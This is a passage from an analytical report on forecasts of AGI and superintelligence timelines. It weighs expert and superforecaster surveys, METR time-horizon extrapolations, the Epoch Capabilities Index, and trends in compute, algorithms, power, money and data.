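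The panel has not yet given AGI dates twice, so the best measure of how its views have changed is a question about AI's impact by 2040. Answers are on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. These changes are small, given that AI progress exceeded many of the panel's other forecasts during those months.

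The ninth survey, which closed on June 10, was about risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains no new forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The panel's published timeline forecasts therefore predate the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Metaculus and Sentinel

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and build up a record of accuracy. Its main question on general AI requires one system to pass four tests:

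- It must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it.
- It must assemble a complicated model car.
- It must score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam and 90% on average.
- It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The exam and the programming problems are now easy for leading AI systems, but the model car task requires robotics. The question could therefore resolve well before superintelligence arrives or, if robotics lags, after it.

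TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reports that in early 2026 Metaculus forecast a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the median forecast was about fifty years away. The article gets the AI Impacts median wrong, so its numbers should be read with some caution, but Sarma and colleagues describe a similar drop, from fifty years to five. According to TechBullion, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%.

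Very few groups have published a forecast for superintelligence itself. One that has is Sentinel, a small forecasting team whose members estimated when an AI system would be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Their individual medians ranged from 2028 to 2050, and the middle one was 2031. At least one member gave a 10% chance of this happening by some point in 2027, and at least one gave a 10% chance or more that it would never happen. Because the team is so small, the 2031 figure depends heavily on who belongs to it.

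### How the forecasts have scored

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about AI test results, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

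| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Based on that result alone, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favor the experts by nearly 4 to 1. Combining all four results would overstate the case for the experts, because faster progress in language models explains all of them.

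The experts may have been more optimistic about their own fields. Experts on climate technology expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

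Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so the scores are little help in choosing between long-range forecasts. The tournament's question on AGI, which is still unresolved, was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance. The experts' median was 9%, but only five experts answered.

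The newer panel has made similar mistakes. Benjamin Todd, a member, compares several forecasts with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). His forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

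Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had put the chance of AI solving one, or helping to, at 60% by 2040. Todd, who was more optimistic than most panelists about benchmarks, had given 7% by the end of 2027.

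Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his selection may favor questions on which AI did well. He does include one question that the cautious majority got right, since AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. This matters for the panel's AGI date because the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's date of 2050 is far too late if progress toward AGI resembles progress on FrontierMath, but it may not be far off if progress resembles the spread of AI through the economy.

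### Who answers and what they know

How each of these groups is selected could affect its forecasts. AI researchers know how the systems work but have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters proved their skill mostly by predicting political events months ahead, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to a technology without precedent. People who choose to specialize in AI forecasting tend to expect a lot from AI. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group with an excellent tournament record and a strong interest in AI, gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. A year earlier, the superforecasters in the institute's tournament had given 1%. The definitions differed, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

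80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecasters, found that every group had moved its estimates earlier and that none was especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement in direction makes the forecasts stronger evidence. The agreement adds some support, but less than the number of respondents suggests, because they all see the same product launches and benchmark charts. For example, if a thousand researchers revise their dates after trying ChatGPT, they are mostly reacting to one piece of evidence.

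They also react to what companies have released. The 1.5-hour starting figure that the panel saw in April excluded Mythos, which Anthropic was already withholding from the public. Outsiders may know even less in future. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents interviews with 25 leading researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to reserve more of their advanced coding and research systems for internal use. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. Lack of access could explain some of that difference, although company staff also have reasons to be optimistic.

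Insiders expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Most of the staff also think AI could handle at least 80% of their own job by then, but only 5% of US workers think so about theirs. Anthropic's employees see its models early and use them heavily. They also profit if investors believe in rapid progress, and many joined because they already believed in it. A survey can't show how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

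Past accuracy is a better guide to how much to discount insiders' forecasts. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the last 18 months, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, "one to two years" would mean one to six years. The ratio may not hold for forecasts of AGI. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted AGI by 2025 and then by the end of 2026, according to TechBullion.

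## Extending the trend in test scores

Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon rely heavily on one chart, which plots the time horizons of successive AI models against their release dates. METR introduced the method behind it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

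### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each result as a pass or a fail. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. An expert estimates the time for any task that has no usable timing. An AI model with suitable software tools then attempts each task, usually six to eight times.

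Next, METR fits a curve to the AI's results. It gives the probability *p* that the AI completes a task that takes a human *t* hours:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

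METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published the result in May. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Its 80% horizon was a little over 3 hours, which corresponds to a β of about 0.85. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at roughly four minutes, but that figure is not reliable. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, estimates in a note on its limits that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones (METR, 2026).

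A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI can be reliable on some 16-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

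### How fast the horizon has grown

| Task set | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original (March 2025) | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| Revised (January 2026) | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Revised (January 2026) | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Revised (January 2026) | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| Expanded (November 2026) | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

The choice of tasks accounts for part of the speed-up in this table. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and tested many of the same models again. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But progress did speed up, because even with the old tasks the doubling time since 2024 was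 only 109 days.

The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and attributed the speedup to reinforcement learning. Companies had been using very little computing power for it, so they could increase the amount quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power, it can grow only as fast as that total. The post therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, although its author still had a median estimate of about three years until AGI.

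The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's results on an expanded set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months.

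### From 16 hours to a year of work

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. Seven doublings take 24 months at 105 days each, or 49 months at 7 months each. The table repeats the calculation for a one-month task (167 working hours) and for 80% reliability, starting from the results for Mythos in March 2026.

| Target | Horizon in March 2026 | Date if doubling takes 105 days | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
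|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task, 50% success | 16 hours | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| One-year task, 50% success | 16 hours | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| One-month task, 80% success | 3.1 hours | November 2027 | July 2029 |
| One-year task, 80% success | 3.1 hours | November 2028 | August 2031 |

All eight dates come from one model's results, and they span more than four years. The confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours adds further uncertainty, because its ends are 2.7 doublings apart, which is 9 months of progress at the faster rate and 19 at the slower one. The November results offer a rough check, since a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach a working year in mid-2028, close to the faster estimate in the table.

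Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder is the ability to complete one-year tasks with 80% reliability. If the length of tasks AI can complete at that reliability keeps doubling every 105 days, it will reach one year in November 2028, a year later than the median forecast he published in August. His date is earlier partly because he expects the doubling time to shrink.

No finite horizon amounts to superintelligence. An AI with a one-year horizon has an even chance of completing a self-contained project that would take one skilled person a year. A superintelligent AI would also do things that no person could do in any amount of time, and those can't be measured in human working hours. It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone.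 METR's tasks at the time of his note involved no interaction with other people, so they could not settle the question.

The horizon can also be defined by comparing the AI's success rate with that of the people METR timed, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. The horizon is then the task length at which people start to do better than the AI. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, used this definition and calculated that figure, more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. If well-motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks as the people METR timed, the horizon would be 35.9 minutes. The estimate changes so much because the two success curves are very close, so a modest change in one greatly shifts the point where they cross. But under the same assumption, the projected date for human-level performance on these tasks moved only from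 early to late 2026.

### The shape of the curve

The table assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and slower if each takes more. If the first doubling takes 105 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, seven doublings take 18 months rather than 24. If each is 10% longer, they take 33 months.

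Early measurements fit all three curves about equally well. After three doublings, the faster and slower curves are each only about a month from the exponential one. METR's error bars have usually been at least one doubling (a factor of two, or 105 days) in each direction. The gap becomes large enough to measure only after most of the disputed period has passed.

Growth could also follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first but levels off at some maximum. At a tenth of the maximum, it is still growing at 90% of its initial percentage rate. METR found that an exponential fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. It did not adopt an S-shaped curve because it saw no slowdown, and without a slowdown, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated maximum. This is a sensible reason for using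 an exponential over the next year or two, but it isn't evidence that there is no maximum.

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized in detail the faster-than-exponential curve in the model behind AI 2027. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 105 days, the horizon would become infinite after 1,050 days. The starting horizon doesn't affect this date, so an AI that can only do one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon at the same time as one that can do 16-hour tasks. titotal also objected that the curve fit METR's historical data poorly.

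Lifland accepted some of the corrections but still expected growth to become faster than exponential, because an AI able to match people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Kwa calls this a good argument. It shows that growth must become faster than exponential at some point if such an AI is ever to exist, but it doesn't show when. In the AI Futures Project's later model, a single number sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Kwa notes that changing this number alone can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it.

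METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and found an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The forum user tdko pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line on an AI 2027 graph reached 4 hours by the end of that year, and thought an eightfold jump within the year was impossible. Mythos was still at about 3 hours the following March. The line was too steep, but at the recent doubling rate, the horizon would reach 4 hours less than six months after the line predicted.

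### What the tasks leave out

The January 2026 set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five and used estimates for the rest. This is why the newest results are so imprecise. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes that the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the critical range of lengths held only 14 tasks in 2025, so passing one or two more could raise a model's measured horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were in machine learning and cybersecurity, which AI companies can easily train for.

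The estimate for Opus 4.6 also depends on choices in the analysis. In a March note by Alexander Barry, METR (2026) recalculated it as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. This happens because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Excluding public tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop is due to a few tasks on which the model excelled.

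Human timings also contain errors. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true task length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, so correcting for these errors lowers the horizons of the strongest models. Using only private tasks and a rough correction of this kind gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes.

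This has a limited effect on the forecast, because the difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is a little over one doubling, or about four months at the fast rate. The effect on the slope is a larger concern, because these corrections shorten the newest models' horizons much more than the older models', which makes recent growth look slower.

Fast growth also weakens the objection that METR times the wrong people. The people it times are skilled, with about five years of experience on average, but they are new to the particular code or problem. Someone who knows the project would be faster, by up to ten times according to Naam. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so it would delay every date in the table by about a year at the fast rate or two years at the slow one. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people timed were also too few, and too closely connected to METR,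 to represent engineers in general.

If AI's performance on real work lags its test scores by a fixed amount, the forecast is delayed but still holds. A growing gap, like the one Naam sees, would be a bigger problem. TechRadar reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, far below what METR's curve would suggest for models with week-long horizons.

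METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. Witkin points out that AI models taking them don't have to work with or against anyone else, and rarely have to conserve scarce resources or face consequences for mistakes. METR itself found that AI models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored the work. OpenAI found that AI did not fail more often at higher-paid freelance software jobs, although pay should roughly track the hours a job takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

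Outside software, horizons can be far shorter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including driving and using a computer by looking at its screen. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. That is a lag of 18 to 23 months at the fast rate, or more than three years at the slow one. Kwa put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Growth was exponential in most of these fields too, which is good evidence of broad progress. But superintelligence has to excel at virtually all cognitive tasks, so its date depends on the slowest fields.

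AI models may have no useful time horizon for some kinds of work. For its November update, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgment, and progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to them. This is the most serious problem for extrapolating the chart to superintelligence, because a few more doublings wouldn't obviously solve it.

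The chart has one successful prediction behind it. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the relation between general test scores and time horizons in 14 earlier models to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos. A month later, METR published "at least 16 hours". The match is less exact than it looks, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons, but it suggests that horizons reflect something that other tests also measure.

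### The October 2026 reanalysis

METR's curve is based on the assumption that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, which examiners developed to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. With it, they estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans.

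The difficulty of tasks for AI rose fairly steadily with the time they took people, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear the same size on METR's chart. On held-out tasks, their curves were more accurate than the usual straight-line assumption on all twelve measures they tried.

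The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the new and old curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the published horizons have grown exponentially, so their paper is consistent with a forecast of a one-month horizon in 2027.

The lack of data on long tasks matters more for longer extrapolations. METR's set of tasks contained nothing over 30 hours, so an extrapolation from 16 hours to a working year lies outside the data after the first doubling. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or unusually steeply with task length in that range. A small gain in ability could lengthen horizons from weeks to years if difficulty rises slowly, while even large gains would barely lengthen them if it rises steeply.

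They recommend publishing two further charts alongside the horizons. One plots each task's difficulty for AI against human time, which would reveal any flat or steep stretches. The other shows how the chance of success at fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes or 4 hours, changes from one model to the next. Where the human times look doubtful, they suggest plotting each model's estimated ability directly. When they did this and rescaled the ability estimates, the result almost exactly matched METR's chart. METR's line may therefore track growing ability at software tasks well, even where the hours on its axis are misleading. But a chart of ability alone doesn't show what level a model would need to complete a year of work, which the forecasters need to know.

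### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) already works this way. The research group Epoch AI computes it from many benchmarks at once. A plain average would be unfair, because different models have taken different tests and some tests are easier. Epoch instead estimates a capability *C* for each model together with a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a* for each benchmark, and looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores under this formula:

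score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared through other models that took both of their tests. Epoch sets the index's arbitrary units by assigning scores to two reference models. The index covers more than software, but no score on it represents human-level ability, let alone superintelligence. Equal gains in score also represent equal gains in capability only if the index's formula is right.

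In Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On separate versions of the index, Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Fable scored 167. The model with the higher overall score can therefore be worse at the work that would speed up AI research. The overall score can also overstate how useful a model is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of the index failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own tasks.

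The public index's growth has sped up once, roughly doubling in early 2024. METR's horizons began to grow faster around the same time, which makes it less likely that METR's change was a quirk of its tasks. Since late 2024, the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is closer to METR's fast rate than to its slow one.

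The evidence that growth sped up again in 2026 comes largely from Mythos. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, Mythos scored well above the trend line through the company's earlier models. Growth is about 1.9 times as fast as before if the new trend starts with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it starts with Opus 4.6. The larger figure is based on only two months of data, which is too little to support it. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend line.

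In May, the skeptic Gary Marcus replied to the excitement in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointing to a graph by Naam in which Mythos was not far off the trend in the public index. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the companies' unreleased models rule this out. The public index therefore gives good evidence of fast, steady growth since 2024 and little evidence of a further acceleration.

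### What happens when a test runs out

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best AI score was about 8% in early 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% using tools. A straight line through these two scores passes 100%, the highest possible score, within another nine months. Under a formula like Epoch's, a second gain in ability as large as the first would raise the score only from 74% to about 99%. Steady progress therefore looks sudden in the middle of a test's range and stalled near the top.

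AI now scores 94% on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which it far exceeded Todd's forecast, so few problems remain unsolved. On a test of 300 questions, luck alone can move a score that high by nearly three points in either direction, so a model at 96% may be no better than one at 94%. Any mistakes in the official answers would also lower the score a perfect model could get.

The speed at which AI masters new tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because designers make the tests slightly too hard for current AI. Kwa says METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. If designers judge this well, models will master the tests in about that time whether or not progress is speeding up.

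Time horizons have no maximum in principle, but any real set of tasks has a longest task, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours from its older set are unreliable. Marcus notes that requiring 80% or 95% success instead of 50% leaves plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks. Eventually, though, METR will need longer tasks. Timing one person on a one-year project takes a year, during which AI horizons would grow about elevenfold if they kept doubling every 105 days.

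## Extending the trends in computing power, money and algorithms

The trend in test scores will continue only as long as its causes do. Each year companies train models with more computing power and better algorithms, and spend more money on both. Some of these inputs depend on chip factories and power stations that take years to build, so forecasters can partly predict them. Sarma and colleagues think computing trends have predictive value. They also report that in early 2026, the central estimates for AGI from forecasting models based on such trends fell in the 2030s.

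### What more computing power buys

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Loss measures how badly the model then predicts text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss *L* falls as a power of training compute *C*:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Another 11% cut takes ten times as much compute again, and halving the loss takes about a million times the original compute. Later versions of the formula add a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero.

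The formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity, another name for loss, of the company's models on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

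The floor, meaning the lowest loss any model could reach, is also unknown. If it were 0.5, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the loss that a better model could remove, but only 9% if it were zero. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a less accurate model can have a lower loss than a more accurate one that is too confident.

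Forecasts that rely on loss alone can be badly wrong. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a method that converts loss into the length of text a model could write before a reader could tell it from human writing. By this method, a model that wrote human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Less than three years later, AI was producing new mathematics at a tiny fraction of that cost. It didn't need to imitate human authors perfectly, and much of its ability came from reinforcement learning, which the method ignores.

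Another approach is to predict test scores directly. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used past data to compare six methods, some based on training compute and others on release dates. For their own forecasts they chose a method based on release dates. It predicted a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, when the best score was about 81%. That is a good forecast, but a method based on release dates can't show how scores would change if the supply of computing power changed.

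### Counting factors of ten

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, a training run that uses it counts as three times as large.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a forecast on this idea in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that training compute was growing roughly threefold a year and that better algorithms added about as much again. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", and argued that another jump of similar size would produce AGI by 2027. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason at length or use tools.

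On his trend line, a leading model in the spring of 2026 would have used about 30 times as much compute as GPT-4, or around 6 × 10²⁶ operations, given Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. On December 4, 2026, McCandlish, now at Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that some of these models advanced the frontier (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

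There may be exceptions to "most." Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from outside the companies, replied to the news in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next big run, which would put that run almost exactly on Aschenbrenner's line. So the largest runs may have kept roughly to Aschenbrenner's schedule, while smaller ones achieved more than he expected.

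His date for AGI depends on comparing AI to schoolchildren, though, and that comparison is the weakest part of his argument. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that school grades can measure AI progress only if ability increases along a single scale. An AI that proves theorems but struggles to make coffee has no obvious grade. Other forecasters instead estimate how much computing a human brain does, but that method also has problems.

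### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI publishes the most widely used estimates.

| Input | Growth per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 4–5 times | Companies rarely disclose it, so Epoch infers most recent values |
| Cost of the largest training runs, since 2016 | 2.4 times | 2.0–3.1 times |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times | Depends on estimates of chip sales |
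| Algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | About 1.8–5.3 times |

Multiplying the growth in training compute by the growth in algorithmic efficiency implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, but the algorithmic part could easily be wrong. Epoch AI estimates software progress from the improvement in capabilities that training compute doesn't explain. If outsiders think a model used four times as much compute as it did, they will miss a fourfold gain from better algorithms. Nesov had estimated that one group of Claude models used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least three times what he now thinks likely.

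Some estimates are far higher. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability may fall by a factor of 60 each year. A commenter points out that this result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models can easily match models like these with less compute, so the estimate is a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

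Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, doubt that algorithms have a single rate of progress. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of those years, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from published work that other inventions multiplied that gain by less than ten.

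The researchers found most of the missing gain when they compared network designs at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM, and its advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of compute. When they accounted for this growth, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

Suppose an algorithm saves a factor of two in a small training run and a factor of four in a run ten times larger. If the larger run happens a year later, a forecaster comparing the two will record a year of algorithmic progress, although the algorithm is the same. Some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress therefore comes from more compute, and would stop if compute stopped growing. Describing the gain as a steady threefold a year also obscures how much of it came from one invention, and nobody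 can predict when the next will come. However, these experiments covered pretraining up to 2023, so they don't measure how much reinforcement learning has added since.

### When growth meets its limits

The final training run uses a small share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips in use around the end of 2025 equaled more than 15 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. At 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five hours and Nesov's 1.5 × 10²⁷ in about three days. Most chips are serving customers or running experiments, so a company could make its largest run several times bigger by moving chips to it. Limits on the total supply matter more, because they constrain all these uses at once.

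**Power.** Those chips needed at least 10 gigawatts. If total computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and chips do 40% more work per watt each year, electricity demand will grow about 2.4-fold a year and reach roughly 130 gigawatts at the start of 2029, more than a quarter of average US electricity use. Utilities are unlikely to build that much in three years, so growth will probably slow during 2028.

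**Money.** Early in 2026, the four biggest US cloud companies planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year. If that grew by 65% a year, it would reach nearly $3 trillion in 2029, or about 8% of US output. Investors might fund this if AI revenue kept multiplying, but probably not if they had only promises of future revenue.

**Chips and memory.** AI chips need a special kind of fast memory. Two of its three main makers, SK Hynix and Micron, had sold their entire 2026 output before the year began. A new memory plant takes two years or more to build, so this shortage could limit computing power before the others do. Manufacturers can switch some capacity from ordinary memory, but that leaves less for phones and computers.

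**Data.** Nesov's revised guess is that the Claude Opus 4 models have 450 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used for each prediction) and were trained on 60 fragments of text for each, or 27 trillion in total. Epoch AI estimates that all public human text comes to about 300 trillion fragments, 11 times as many. In efficient training, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so a company would run out of public human text after increasing compute about 120 times, which takes a little over three years at the usual growth rate. Companies can also reuse text or have AI write more.

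These are rough calculations, and any of them could be wrong by a year or two. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint. That is far larger than any run in Nesov's estimates. Physical limits are therefore a weak objection to a forecast for 2027, but a strong one to any forecast that needs today's growth to last into the 2030s. This is a reason to expect faster progress in the next few years than in the decade after, as Alexander does in his front-loaded forecast for AGI.

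### Could progress continue without more compute?

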